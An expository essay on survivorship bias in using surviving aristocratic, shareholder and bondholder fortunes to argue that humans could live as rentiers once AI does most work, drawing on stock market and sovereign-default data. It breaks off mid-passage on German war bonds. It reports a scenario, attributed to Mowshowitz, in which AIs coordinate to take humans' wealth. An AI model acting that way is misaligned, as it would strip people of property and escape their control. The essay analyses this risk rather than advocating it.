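# Survivorship bias in citing long-lived rentier fortunes as evidence of secure ownership

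## The argument from old fortunes, and why survivors can mislead

A rentier is a person or institution that lives on income from property, such as rent, interest or dividends, rather than on work. Landed families, holders of government bonds and endowed colleges have lived this way, some of them for centuries. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted long enough to be noticed. This error is easy to make with old fortunes because families that still own their estates appear in guidebooks and rich lists, while those that lost them centuries ago mostly do not.

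Writers on artificial intelligence cite such fortunes in an argument about the future. If AI systems come to do nearly all useful work, wages will disappear, but people might still own shares, land and bonds and live on the proceeds. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who doubts that this would last, describes the hope that humanity will become "a rentier class living well off the vast economic productivity of the AI economy".

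People in that world would hold passive title, a legal right to property or income whose holder neither runs the asset nor commands the force that protects it. A pensioner with an index fund holds passive title, as does a landlord who leaves the estate to a manager and relies on the police to keep squatters out. A reigning king does not, even if he is idle, because he commands the soldiers.

### The argument in three steps

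1. Some owners who neither worked nor ruled kept their wealth for centuries.
2. So passive title can be secure.
3. So humans could live as rentiers in an economy that AIs run.

Nobody puts it quite so baldly, and it would be unfair to pin the whole chain on any one writer.

The picture behind step 3 comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who in 2009 compared a future among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so whether the locals value those skills matters less than whether they obey the law and leave a foreigner's savings alone. Hanson argued that if robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves, our "retirement income" should buy a comfortable but not central place in their world. He returned to the comparison in *Retiring Humans*, after a talk to about 70 retired people. They took to the analogy,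 but many thought that empathy alone stops others from killing retirees and taking their things. Hanson thinks there are economic reasons as well.

The historical cases come from Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights*, which mainly argues that AIs with property of their own would have reason to leave human property alone. Assadi uses the cases to answer the objection that technologically stronger societies have routinely stripped weaker ones of everything. He replies that the British did not confiscate all property in India, where some royal houses older than British rule kept their lands until 1948, and that neither the Mongols nor the Spanish conquistadors seized everything their subjects owned. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he added that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles and that the Mexican city of Tlaxcala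 kept some of its land. He also said that the Mongols meant to kill the Chinese and turn the country into pasture, until the nobleman Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax it instead.

Assadi concludes only that total expropriation together with genocide "seems quite rare", as he told Filan. (Expropriation means that a state or other power takes property and pays nothing for it, or much less than it is worth.) Filan objected that conquerors often enslaved people even where they did not take everything, and Assadi granted that partial seizures happen, can be economically rational, and will go on happening. He also gives counterexamples. The United States stripped the Cherokees of their land under Andrew Jackson, after they had made treaties with the federal government and taken up modern farming. In Tasmania, British settlers took the whole island, and the island's indigenous people all but died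 out.

Apart from its length, this list has two problems as evidence about passive owners. The first is that hardly anyone on it was passive. Assadi's own explanation for the Aztec nobles is that keeping them made Mexico easier to run, and the Mongols delegated because there were so few of them. These owners had something the conqueror needed. The Indian princes also had a strong protector, the British Raj. A protector is the ruler, state, army, court or political coalition whose backing makes a title enforceable. The royal house of Hyderabad, Assadi's example in the interview, lost its lands in 1948, just after the Raj ended. That case is equally consistent with passive title being secure and with its being as secure as its protector.

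The other difficulty is how Assadi treats the losses. He sets the Cherokee removal aside as a poor guide to AI behavior because, in his view, it hurt American interests by teaching other tribes that the United States broke its word. That may be fair when predicting what a calculating AI would do, but an estimate of how often owners lost their property should include the Cherokees, who lost their land whether or not taking it was sensible.

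### "It can happen" and "it usually happens"

Step 2 of the argument is true if "can" means only that the thing is possible. One family that held its land for 400 years without working or ruling refutes the claim that passive title never lasts, however many other families were ruined. But people who ask whether it is safe to depend on passive title want to know how often it lasts, and for that they need to know how many families started with it as well as how many kept it. Ten surviving families would look the same whether there were originally 12 or 3,000, but only the first survival rate would be reassuring.

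The full fraction is a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs across a whole reference class, before anyone considers the details of a single case. The reference class is the set of past cases treated as comparable to the one in question. Choosing it is harder than it sounds, as readers of the LessWrong copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* found when they argued over European nobles. One commenter wrote that the heirs of the nobility are still very rich on average, so history supports the rentiers' case. Another replied that "you notice the royals who made it not the royals who didn't", and cited the French royals, the Ottoman caliphate and the Qing dynasty as counterexamples.

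Another commenter objected that the optimists were really talking about British peers. The commenter quoted Wikipedia figures that put the number of nobles in 18th-century Europe at roughly 3 to 4 million. England and Scotland had 322 peers between them when they united in 1707. Even with ten relatives for each peer, that is about one European noble in a thousand, from a country that went on to avoid both revolution and conquest. The comparison is rough, since many continental nobles owned little land and had no rental income, but it shows how much the answer can depend on which nobles one has in mind. One participant asked for a pie chart of what became of aristocrats during the Industrial Revolution, but nobody in the thread had one.

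The reply about the Qing and the Ottomans relies on a sample that is no better. Spectacular ruin is memorable too, and a list of fallen dynasties leaves out the owners who quietly went on collecting rent.

### What Wald knew about the missing planes

The standard illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War, when the mathematician Abraham Wald belonged to Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, which worked for the American military. In the popular story, officers wanted to put armor where returning bombers had the most bullet holes, and Wald told them to armor the engines instead, because the planes hit there had not come back. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the dramatic parts of this story, and Wald's memoranda contain no advice on armor. The reasoning is better supported. W. Allen Wallis, another member of the group,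 recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald saw why returning planes would have few hits on their vulnerable parts.

Wald knew how many planes had set out, which is the fact that matters most for old fortunes and one that retellings tend to skip. Wald's *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), the Center for Naval Analyses reprint of his memoranda, gives an example in which 400 planes go into combat, 320 return without a hit and 60 return with one to five hits. Anyone who inspected only the returning planes would find 60 that enemy fire had struck and none that it had brought down. But 400 planes set out, so 20 are missing. If enemy fire brought down all 20, it hit 80 planes and destroyed a quarter of them.

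Wald could then estimate how deadly a single hit was. Suppose that every hit has the same chance of downing a plane, whatever hits came before. Let q be the chance of surviving one hit, and let a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on be the shares of all 400 planes that returned with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on. Then

a₁/q + a₂/q² + a₃/q³ + a₄/q⁴ + a₅/q⁵ = 1 − a₀

Dividing a₂ by q², for instance, scales up the number of planes that came home with two hits to the number that would have done so if the bullets had been harmless. The scaled-up groups must add up to all the planes the enemy hit, which is the right-hand side. With the example's numbers, q is about 0.851, so each hit had roughly a 15% chance of bringing a plane down.

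In a second example, only 30% of the planes return untouched, compared with 80% in the first, but the chance that a hit downs a plane hardly changes, at 13%. How often planes get hit and how deadly a hit is are separate quantities. The same is true for owners, if we treat the fall of a protector as the hit. A family may have kept its land for 300 years because families in its position survive the fall of their protectors, or because its protector never fell, and we can't tell which from its long record.

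### A worked example with 1,000 owners

To account for owners who lost their property, as Wald accounted for planes that did not return, one needs to know how many owners there were at the start. This requires tracking a cohort of all the owners of a given kind from a starting date, whether or not they keep their property. The cohort can then be used to estimate the annual loss rate, which is the chance that an owner who still holds the property at the start of a year loses it during that year. If this rate stays constant at h, the share of owners left after t years is (1 − h)ᵗ.

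One weakness of the comparison with retirement is that a small annual risk of loss adds up over long periods. If the risk is half a percent a year, a retiree has an 88% chance of keeping the savings for 25 years, while a line of heirs has a 37% chance of keeping a fortune for 200 years.

Now take 1,000 owners. Half of them have a protector and lose their property at 0.2% a year. The other half have none and lose it at 2% a year. An owner without a protector may hang on for a long time, through habit or because nobody has yet troubled to take the asset. The figures are invented, and they give the following:

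| Years elapsed | Protected owners left | Unprotected owners left | Protected share of survivors | Annual loss rate among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 1.10% |
| 50 | 452 | 182 | 71% | 0.72% |
| 100 | 409 | 66 | 86% | 0.45% |
| 200 | 335 | 9 | 97% | 0.25% |

After 200 years about 344 fortunes remain, and 335 of them (97%) had a protector all along. Someone who studied only the survivors could learn almost nothing about unprotected owners, most of whom lost their property within the first 35 years. The last column shows that losses among the remaining owners fall from 1.1% a year to a quarter of a percent because the vulnerable owners drop out. This makes ownership seem to grow safer with age, even though no owner in the example became any safer.

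Now suppose that the protector of those 335 owners falls in year 200. Based on their own history, we would expect about 303 of them to still have their property 50 years later, but at the unprotected rate only 122 would. Their two centuries of unbroken possession would be a poor guide to the next 50 years, even though the record is accurate. This is the case that matters for the argument about AI, because the skeptics worry that human owners might lose the backing they have now.

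The example depends on the gap between the two rates. If both groups lost property at 0.2% a year, 670 owners would remain, half of them unprotected, and the survivors would represent everybody fairly well. Because the table uses made-up numbers, it shows only how old fortunes could mislead. Finding out whether they do requires careful estimates of the real rates from incomplete records.

### Four things that "the fortune survived" can mean

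So far we have assumed that an owner either keeps the property or loses it. Real cases are less clear-cut, and much of the disagreement about aristocrats comes from people using "survived" to mean different outcomes.

An owner may keep the title, meaning that the land or bond is still legally theirs. Some Indian royal houses survived British rule in this sense. When a state takes the title, it sometimes pays the owner. The compensation ratio measures the owner's loss by dividing the real value they received by the asset's value before the taking. Someone who gets 30 for land worth 100 has a ratio of 0.3, which leaves them much better off than an owner who gets nothing and much worse off than one who gets 90.

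An owner can keep title to property and still lose its real value, meaning what the property or its income will buy. Inflation destroys the purchasing power of a money claim but leaves the legal right intact, so a register of owners would not show the loss. A bond that pays a fixed 100 a year still pays 100 after a century of 3% inflation, but the payment buys what about 5 bought at the start.

An owner can also keep a fortune's title and real value while its share of all wealth shrinks. This is called dilution when it happens because new wealth arises elsewhere, without anyone taking anything from the owner. If a fortune grows by 1% a year after inflation while total wealth grows by 3%, then after 200 years the fortune is seven times its original size, but its share of total wealth is a fiftieth of what it was.

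Millidge is mostly describing dilution. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the landed aristocracy owns most of the capital and controls politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution, but is a minor player at best within 100 to 200 years. This happened partly because the new wealth lay in factories and railways, often in new firms that established landowners could not easily buy into. Matthew Barnett reads the same history as good news in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*. Barnett argues that the new wealth mostly did not come at the landowners' expense, so "many individual aristocrats still prospered", and that humans could likewise lose their dominance and live well. Both writers could be right, because Millidge is describing the aristocracy's standing as a class and Barnett the prosperity of its members. But Barnett's "many" is again a count of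 survivors, without the total number of aristocrats to compare it with.

Other writers assume that ownership is secure and ask only how wealth would be divided. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel work out who would own what once capital can fully replace labor. They conclude that without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything would end up with those who were richest at the transition, or their heirs, and in particular with those who saved and invested most aggressively. They mention that shocks such as large wars have reset inherited wealth in the past, and suggest that a more stable world with AI might have none. Leaving out such shocks is a reasonable simplification when estimating how wealth would be divided, but anyone asking whether ownership is secure needs to count them.

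The last outcome is control, meaning a say over the state, the courts and the force that protects property. Passive owners by definition do not command that force, but they may still have votes or influential friends, and they can lose these even while they keep collecting rents. A reader commenting on Patel's essay *Give AIs a stake in the future* remarked that groups that lost all their economic power but kept political power "seem rare or nonexistent", and cited the European aristocracy.

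The four outcomes are separate, but one loss can lead to another. Barnett's optimism requires that owners can lose share and control while keeping title and real value intact. Pessimists expect owners who have become a small and useless part of the economy to lose their influence, then their protector, and then their property. History can at least show how often that happened.

### The claim to be tested

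Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes the pessimists' case in *Dos Capital*, a January 2026 reply to Trammell and Patel. He expects that if humans keep a great deal of wealth after losing their power, AIs will coordinate to take it while respecting one another's property. He says this happened "commonly" in the past when groups without power held a large share of the wealth. The essay also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, on whether property ownership has survived changes this large: "It certainly hasn't been historically!" Both may well be right, but neither gives a count, so "commonly" is no better supported than the optimists' "many".

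In testable form, the claim is that more than half of the owners who lost their protectors also lost their property, either to expropriation or to inflation. Losing property includes keeping the title but losing most of the real value. The claim may be false, and it would be if most of these owners kept most of their real wealth after their protectors fell. A high compensation ratio counts as evidence that they did. The claim would also matter much less if owners with solid protectors lost their property about as often, since protection would then have little to do with the losses.

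A historian who infers from the state's seizure of a family's land that the family had lost its protector is assuming the claim instead of testing it. The historian needs separate evidence that the protector fell, such as a defeat in war, an abdication, a wider franchise or the departure of a colonial power, and must also count the owners who kept their property after that date.

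## Investors in the stock markets open in 1900

Most shareholders are passive owners, and stock exchanges have left better records than most landed families because they publish prices while they are open. Economists can follow a group of markets from a chosen date, including those that later closed. Yet for decades researchers mostly used American and British data. *The Worldwide Equity Premium* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2006) quotes the economist Zvi Bodie, who pointed out that 36 stock markets were active in 1900 and asked why researchers looked at only two. He answered that many of the others had no 100-year history to study.

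### How survival flatters a market's record

*Survival* (Brown, Goetzmann and Ross, 1995) analyzes how survivorship bias affects investment returns. An investor at the start did not know which assets would last and had to allow for the chance of owning one that failed. The average return on the assets that survived is therefore higher than the investor could reasonably have expected.

An invented example shows how much survivorship bias can inflate apparent returns. A market starts at 100 and each year rises or falls by 50 points with equal probability. If it reaches zero, it closes permanently and shareholders lose everything. Over four years there are 16 equally likely sequences of rises and falls. The market closes in six of them and is still open in the other ten, at an average of 160. The average across all 16 is 100, so an investor at the start could expect only to break even. A historian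 with data only for the open markets would report an average gain of 60%.

The example also reproduces two less obvious results from *Survival*. The first is that riskier markets seem to return more when only survivors are counted. If the market moves by 25 points a year instead of 50, it closes in only one of the 16 sequences, and the survivors gain 7% on average. Neither market has an average gain across all 16 sequences, but the riskier one appears far more rewarding because it needed more luck to stay open. The second result is that the survivors' gains are larger in the early years. In the 50-point version, they average 20 points in each of the first two years and 10 in each of the last two.

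### Thirty-nine markets, including the interrupted ones

Jorion and Goetzmann collected share-price indexes for 39 markets, going back to the 1920s, in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (1999). Between 1921 and 1996, American share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, faster than in any other country. The median for the other countries was 0.8%. At those rates, 100 invested for 75 years grows to about 2,350 in the United States and about 180 in the median country, excluding dividends.

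Many stock market series have gaps where war or revolution closed the exchange, and the result depends on how one fills them. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the working paper *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997) describes three world indexes for 1921 to 1995. The first counts each market only from its last break, and it grew by 5.35% a year. The second links the prices on either side of a temporary closure, so it includes the loss in between, but it leaves out markets that closed permanently. It grew by 4.86% a year. The third assumes that each failed market lost half its value, and it grew by 4.74% a year.

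The highest and lowest figures differ by about 0.6 of a percentage point a year, enough to make the final sum about 50% larger over the whole period. The assumption that failed markets lost half their value is a guess, and it understates the loss where a new government took companies without payment. Prices usually began to fall before the exchange closed. In the year before trading stopped, they fell by 27% in markets that never reopened and by 16% in markets that later recovered. A record that ends on the last day of trading therefore includes only part of the loss.

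Jorion and Goetzmann's indexes leave out dividends, so they may exaggerate how unusual America was. Dimson and colleagues point out that only four markets besides the American and British ones had dividend data from before 1970. Their own database includes dividends, but all 17 countries in it had survived. In that database, American shares returned 6.5% a year after inflation from 1900 to 2005, against 5.2% for the rest of the world, and shares in Australia, Sweden and South Africa did better still.

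Besides the omission of failed markets, Chambers, Dimson and colleagues (2023) warn in *Long-Run Asset Returns* about success bias, which comes from studying the market that did best, and easy-data bias, which comes from starting where the good records start, often just after a disaster. In 2002 the standard series for Germany began in 1952 and the one for Japan in 1971, so both left out the Second World War. In the standard sources for 16 countries, returns averaged three percentage points a year higher than over the full period from 1900. This gap is several times the effect of failed markets on Goetzmann and Jorion's world index.

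Similar mistakes can occur within a single market. For the years from 1919 to 1935, a widely used British index consisted of 30 shares picked from the largest companies of 1935. An investor buying those shares in 1919 would have had to know which companies would grow. After Dimson and colleagues corrected the index, the average annual return of British shares above that of short-term government debt fell from 10.6% to 5.2%.

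Attributing a survivor's whole advantage to luck would also be a mistake. *Inference About Survivors* (2011) argues that the usual correction is generally too severe unless all assets, whether or not they survived, had the same expected return. If American shareholders in 1900 already had safer borders and more reliable courts than Russian shareholders, investors could reasonably have expected part of the later difference in returns.

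### The chance of a loss over 30 years

Average returns are a poor guide to how often owners end up worse off. In *Stocks for the Long Run?*, Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2021) estimated the chance that money left in a developed country's shares for 30 years, with dividends reinvested, would buy less at the end than at the start. They used about 2,700 combined years of returns from 39 countries, including the periods of war, hyperinflation, revolution and market closure that earlier researchers had often left out.

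The three economists included each country from the point when people at the time would have considered it developed, because choosing countries that are rich today would have reintroduced survivorship bias. A country qualified before 1948 if less than half of its workers were in agriculture, and from 1948 if it belonged to the OECD, a group of richer economies, or its predecessor. The economists then simulated 30-year investments by drawing blocks of consecutive months from the historical record, which keeps the months of a long crash or inflation together.

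The estimated chance of a loss after inflation was 12.1%, compared with 1.2% using American data alone. In the worst 5% of outcomes, an investor ended with 47 cents or less for each dollar invested, and in the worst 1%, with 14 cents or less. Japan had the world's largest stock market at the end of 1989, and its shares lost 21% after inflation over the next 30 years. The estimated chance of a result that bad, based only on the American record, would have been 0.5%.

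In a companion paper, *The Long-Horizon Returns of Stocks, Bonds, and Bills* (2021), Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty used data from 38 countries for 1890 to 2019 to compare domestic shares with government debt and foreign shares (a portfolio of all other developed markets, weighted by size).

| Holding | Chance of a real loss over 30 years | Chance if domestic shares also lose |
|---|---|---|
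| Domestic shares | 12.6% | n/a |
| Foreign shares | 4.1% | 12.8% |
| Government bonds | 26.8% | 61.0% |
| Short-term government bills | 36.9% | 60.4% |

Spreading money across countries cut the risk by about two-thirds, even with the added exchange-rate risk. Adding the home government's bonds protects investors less, because the inflations and wars that ruin a country's shareholders often ruin its bondholders too. Foreign shares also become riskier when domestic ones do badly, but a 12.8% chance of loss is still far lower than 61%.

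These figures assume that nobody spends the dividends, but rentiers do. *Beyond the Status Quo* (2024), by Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty, comes closer to a rentier's position because it models an American couple who live on their savings in retirement. The best fixed mix, based on returns from 39 countries, was one-third domestic shares and two-thirds foreign shares. Under a common rule that sets retirement spending at about 4% of savings, the couple had a 7.0% chance of running out of money with that mix, compared with 16.9% if they held 60% in domestic shares and 40% in bonds.

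None of these percentages is a rate of expropriation. Japanese investors lost money after 1989 because they had paid too much for their shares, not because anyone took them. But the sample contains only developed countries, so it leaves out the two best-known cases in which shareholders lost everything, Russia in 1917 and China in 1949. Neither country would have qualified as developed, because most of its people worked on the land.

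### Why total losses barely lower the world average

In 2006, Dimson, Marsh and Staunton's database covered 17 countries, which they estimated had made up 90% of the world's share value in 1900. Among the missing markets, Russia was the largest, with just under 5%. Austria-Hungary had about 2%, Latin America about 1.5% and China 0.4%.

To find the largest error these gaps could cause, Dimson and colleagues supposed that every missing market became worthless in a single year. Let S be the share of the starting value that survived, R the annual return on the surviving markets and T the number of years. Each unit of money invested across the whole world then grows to

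S × (1 + R)ᵀ

which is the same as growing each year by a factor of

S^(1/T) × (1 + R)

Losing a tenth of the world's shares lowers a worldwide investor's return over 106 years by about 0.1 percentage points a year, since 0.9^(1/106) is about 0.999. At the world index's real return of 5.75% a year, 100 invested at the start of 1900 grows to about 37,500 by the end of 2005. If a tenth of the money disappears at the start, the result is about 33,700, a return of 5.65% a year.

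Dimson and colleagues conclude that worries about failed markets are overstated for the world average. They cite Li and Xu's 2002 theoretical argument that survivorship could explain the high historical returns on shares only if markets had been extremely unlikely to last. Too many markets lasted for that to be plausible.

The 2013 edition of their yearbook replaced the hypothetical loss with actual cases. It added Austria, Russia and China, and treated investors in Russia in 1917 and in China in 1949 as having lost everything (Credit Suisse, 2013). The long-run real return on world government bonds fell only from 1.75% to 1.70% a year.

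Russia and China mattered more in the bond index than in the share index because the bond index weights countries by the size of their economies. The Russian loss alone lowered the annual return by 0.10 percentage points, and the Chinese loss alone by 0.12. A one-time loss of a little over a tenth of the portfolio lowers the annual return by about that much over 113 years. The net change was smaller because bonds in the added countries had done slightly better than the rest in other years.

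Dimson and colleagues mention the argument that revolutionary governments redistributed the companies rather than destroying them, but doubt that it would have persuaded the shareholders. A transfer to the state counts as a total loss when judging whether ownership is secure. Dimson and colleagues add that shareholders in companies with large assets abroad, such as Chinese firms with property in Hong Kong, may have saved a small part of their money.

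The database now covers 35 markets, 21 of them with continuous histories from 1900 to 2025 (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*). These countries had over 98% of the world's share value in 1900, according to the project's page, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Global Investment Returns*. Even if the remaining 2% had immediately become worthless, a worldwide investor's annual return would have been less than 0.02 percentage points lower.

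The losses are much clearer in smaller groups of countries. Before adjusting for inflation, a dollar invested in developed-market shares in 1900 had grown to $28,402 by the end of 2025, but a dollar in emerging-market shares had grown to only $4,404. For bonds the figures were $228 and $26, a gap caused mainly by the collapse of emerging-market bonds in the 1940s. Since 1960, however, emerging-market shares have returned more than developed-market shares.

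### One country or many

Dimson and colleagues note that investors in 1900 typically held a small number of domestic securities from a few industries. Investors diversified across the whole world, who would hardly have noticed the end of the Russian market, were therefore unusual, and Russian shareholders with no assets abroad were left with nothing.

The risk to investors in 1900 looks higher when measured by the number of markets than by their value. At least 33 of today's countries had stock exchanges in 1900, and the exchanges in at least five places (Russia, China, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland), about 15% of the markets, later ended in disaster. These markets made up at most 7% or 8% of the total value, since Russia, Austria-Hungary and China together accounted for no more than that.

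Shareholders could also fare very differently across the countries whose markets survived. The table uses figures from Dimson and colleagues for 1900 to 2005. The middle column gives the longest period over which shareholders had a real loss, even with dividends reinvested. The last column uses each country's average real dividend growth rate to show how the income from the shares changed.

| Market | Longest period with a real loss | Real dividends in 2005 for every 100 in 1900 |
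|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 years | 400 |
| United Kingdom | 22 years | 190 |
| France | 53 years | 46 |
| Germany | 55 years | 19 |
| Japan | 51 years | 8 |
| World | 20 years | 225 |

A Japanese rentier family that spent its dividends and kept its capital in the stock market would have seen its real income fall by more than 90%, even though the market survived, the family kept legal title to its holdings, and Japan became one of the richest countries in the world. This estimate uses dividends from an index whose member companies change, so a family that never replaced a share would have had a different result.

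Germany and Japan also bear on the claim that owners who lose their protectors lose their property. Both states lost the war in 1945, which is evidence, independent of the investors' losses, that the protector fell. From 1939 to 1948, German shares lost 88% of their real value and Japanese shares 96%. Part of the Japanese loss came from the breakup of the zaibatsu, the large industrial cartels, and the distribution of their shares to workers.

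The German and Japanese markets then recovered. An investor who held shares from the start of 1939 to the end of 1959 and reinvested every dividend ended with about five times the original sum in Germany and about two-thirds of it in Japan. Shareholders in Russia and China had no such recovery, because the new governments there did not accept private ownership of companies. Four countries are too few to estimate a rate, but these cases suggest that the new ruler's attitude to property matters as much as the old ruler's fall.

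An owner with shares in many countries doesn't depend on any single state for protection. But foreign owners have little influence over the states that guard their property, and a state in conflict with their home country may single them out. Investment Officer, a trade publication, reported from the launch of the 2026 yearbook that the data include total losses in Russia in 1917 and 2022, and the destruction of German bonds in the hyperinflation of 1922 to 1923. The 2022 loss fell on foreign holders, whom Russia prevented from selling after it invaded Ukraine, while Russian residents could trade again within weeks.

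World portfolios are also less evenly spread than they were. Dimson and colleagues put the American share of world stock market value at about 62%. Russia's failure cost a worldwide investor little because Russia was under 5% of the world market, but a similar failure in the United States would now take more than half of the investor's money. Diversification protects owners only while their property is spread across several independent protectors of similar weight, which may or may not be the case in an AI-run economy.

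### Markets that left no records

According to CFA Institute's *What Price Risk?*, critics faulted the early work of Dimson, Marsh and Staunton for leaving out markets that went bust. The later editions largely address this criticism. A harder objection is that no usable data survive for some companies and markets. Chambers and colleagues quote the journalist Jason Zweig, who notes that more than 300 American companies had started by 1801 and that most disappeared without leaving a record of what their investors lost. The earliest data in a well-known history of American shares covered seven bank stocks, all chosen because they had not failed.

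The same history left out the Second Bank of the United States, a single company that at its peak made up almost 30% of the American market. Its shares fell from $120 to $1.50 after the Panic of 1837. The economist Richard Grossman tried different assumptions about shares that vanished from British price lists between 1871 and 1913. An index that starts at 100 ends anywhere between 400 and 1,700, depending on the assumption.

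British railways, coal, steel and shipbuilding also lack continuous share histories because postwar governments nationalized them, according to Credit Suisse's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2015*. An industry study that requires an unbroken series will therefore exclude the owners whose holdings the state took over.

Dimson and colleagues' formula partly answers the objection, since it needs only the missing markets' starting value and not their later prices. That value is uncertain because nobody compiled world totals in 1900, and the 2006 estimate combines figures for 1913 with what the three economists call informed guesses. But the guesses would have to be badly wrong to change the result much. If the missing markets had made up 20% of the value of the world's shares instead of 10%, and had all become worthless, including them would still lower the annual return by only about 0.2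 of a percentage point.

The missing records are a more serious problem for estimating the risk to someone who owned shares in only one company or one country. That estimate requires a count of failures, and historians often cannot tell whether a company that disappears from the price lists went bankrupt or was bought at a good price.

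## Holders of government bonds since 1815

Government bonds leave a fuller record of failure than shares do. A country that defaults usually survives, and its creditors have good reason to keep track of what it owes them, whereas a bankrupt company disappears from the price lists. Bondholders are also among the most passive owners, since they hold only a government's promise to pay interest and return the principal.

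Foreign bondholders lend to another country's government, usually in pounds, dollars or some other money that it can't print. Domestic bondholders lend to their own government in its own currency. In the twentieth century the domestic holders mostly seem to have done worse, even though they had courts, newspapers and often votes in the country that owed them money.

### What foreign lenders earned

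Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch (2022), in *Sovereign Bonds Since Waterloo*, collected 266,000 monthly prices of foreign-currency government bonds that traded in London and New York between 1815 and 2016. The bonds came from up to 91 countries, including many that defaulted. The returns are "ex post", meaning that they reflect what holders received and not what governments had promised. For any period, the return is

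(price at the end + interest actually paid) / price at the start − 1

A default lowers a bondholder's return because the price falls and the interest stops. Suppose a hypothetical bond costs 90 and pays 6 a year. If the government stops paying and the price drops to 45, the holder's return for that year is −50%. If, a year later, creditors accept a replacement bond worth 55, the second year's return is +22%. The holder has lost 39% over the two years, but an index that recorded only promised interest would show a gain.

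Counted this way, foreign government bonds returned an average of more than 6% a year after inflation, through two centuries of defaults, major wars and global crises. That was 3 to 4 percentage points more than American or British government bonds, and far above the 1.7% a year on the world government bond index, which is corrected for the total losses in Russia and China.

Lenders could earn this much from governments that kept defaulting because they charged high interest from the start. If a safe bond pays 2%, a risky one pays 7%, and each default destroys 42% of the risky bond's value, the extra 5 points a year cover a default roughly every eight years. If the government defaults less often than that, the lender earns more than someone who bought the safe bond.

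Rentiers get this protection only if they save part of the interest. A family that spends the full 7% each year has no reserve when a default comes, and its income falls to about 4% of the original sum. The average also describes a lender who holds bonds from many countries, whereas French savers had put a large part of their foreign investments into Russian bonds by 1914.

### What a default cost

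Average returns don't show how much property creditors kept when a government stopped paying. Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Sovereign Haircuts*, measured this for private foreign creditors since 1815. They studied 327 restructurings, which are deals that replace old debt with new debt on worse terms. A creditor's loss in such a deal is known as a haircut:

H = 1 − (present value of the new debt) / (present value of the old debt, with unpaid interest)

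Present value is what a stream of future payments is worth today. Apart from technicalities about when and how to value the old debt, the haircut is one minus the compensation ratio, so a 40% haircut means a ratio of 0.6.

Some governments needed several deals to end one default, and counting each deal separately understates the losses. Suppose the first deal covers half of a country's debt and cuts the value of that half by 20%. A creditor with a proportional share of all the debt keeps 90% of its value. If a second deal then covers all the debt and cuts its value by 40%, the creditor keeps 60% of that 90%, or 54%, a total loss of 46%. Brazil went through six deals in the 1980s and 1990s, with haircuts ranging from −9% (a small gain for creditors) to 29%. The combined loss over the 13 years was 46.6%.

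Graf von Luckner and colleagues therefore also calculated combined losses for 205 default spells. Each spell lasted from the first missed payment or similar event until a deal that held for at least two years.

| Defaults | Cases | Loss at the 25th percentile | Median loss | Loss at the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single restructurings, all years | 327 | 18% | 38% | 65% |
| Default spells, all years | 205 | 17% | 42% | 79% |
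| Default spells on bonds, 1815–1970 | 106 | 12% | 42% | 80% |
| Default spells on bank loans, 1970–1997 | 55 | 22% | 45% | 75% |
| Default spells on bonds, 1998–2023 | 44 | 21% | 39% | 73% |

Creditors lost everything in ten of the 327 restructurings, or about 3%. The largest of these losses came in Russia, where payments stopped in 1917 and Lenin's government cancelled the foreign debt early in 1918. The debt was worth about $24 billion in 2020 prices. Moscow settled small parts of it with British creditors in 1986 and French creditors in 1997, but most of it remains unpaid.

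This evidence counts against the claim that passive owners are usually expropriated. In the median default, creditors kept 58% of the value of their claims. These figures exclude lenders to governments that never defaulted, so they overstate the losses of bondholders as a whole, which is the opposite bias to that of a list of old fortunes.

The evidence better supports the narrower claim, about owners who lost their protectors. A foreign lender depends heavily on the government that signed the contract, since its successor may not feel bound by it. Creditors lost about 60% on average in defaults that overlapped with a major war, a revolution or the break-up of the country, against about 40% in other defaults. Nine of the ten total losses followed a revolution, a foreign intervention or annexation, or the end of an empire. In Mexico, the restored republic voided the debts of Maximilian, the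 French-installed emperor, and in Cuba, Castro repudiated all of the country's foreign debt. The exception is the Dominican Republic, whose parliament declared the debts illegitimate in 1872.

Even so, 60% is the average loss when governments defaulted, not the chance of losing one's property after a regime falls. The comparison leaves out governments that went through a war or revolution and kept paying. Other factors may also explain some of the difference. When Graf von Luckner and colleagues adjusted for the debtor's income, its debts and the length of the default, revolutions were associated with only about 6.5 percentage points of extra loss, and the estimate was statistically weak. That adjustment might go too far, though, because a revolution can itself prolong a default.

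The median haircut probably understates creditors' losses, for two reasons. First, each case counts once, so Latvia's $109 million has the same weight as Russia's $24 billion. Second, creditors had to wait a long time for a settlement. Defaults lasted well over 20 years on average before 1870 and about 8 years since 1970. The haircut includes unpaid interest, but a widow living on her coupons could not wait two decades for it. If she sold when the price was lowest, the buyer received the settlement and she lost much more than the recorded haircut.

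### German, French and British savers after 1914

The German Empire paid for the First World War largely by borrowing from its own citizens. According to 1914-1918-online's *War Finance and Monetary Consequences*, the government put military spending in the part of the budget financed by credit. It reasoned that a successful war, like a public investment, would benefit future generations, who could therefore help repay the loans.

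Germany lost the war, and the emperor, who had been the savers' protector, abdicated in November 1918. The republic that followed kept the debts on its books while prices rose out of control. When it introduced a new currency in November 1923, one new mark replaced a trillion old ones. The holder of a 1,000-mark war bond still had a valid claim to 1,000 old marks, worth a billionth of a new mark.

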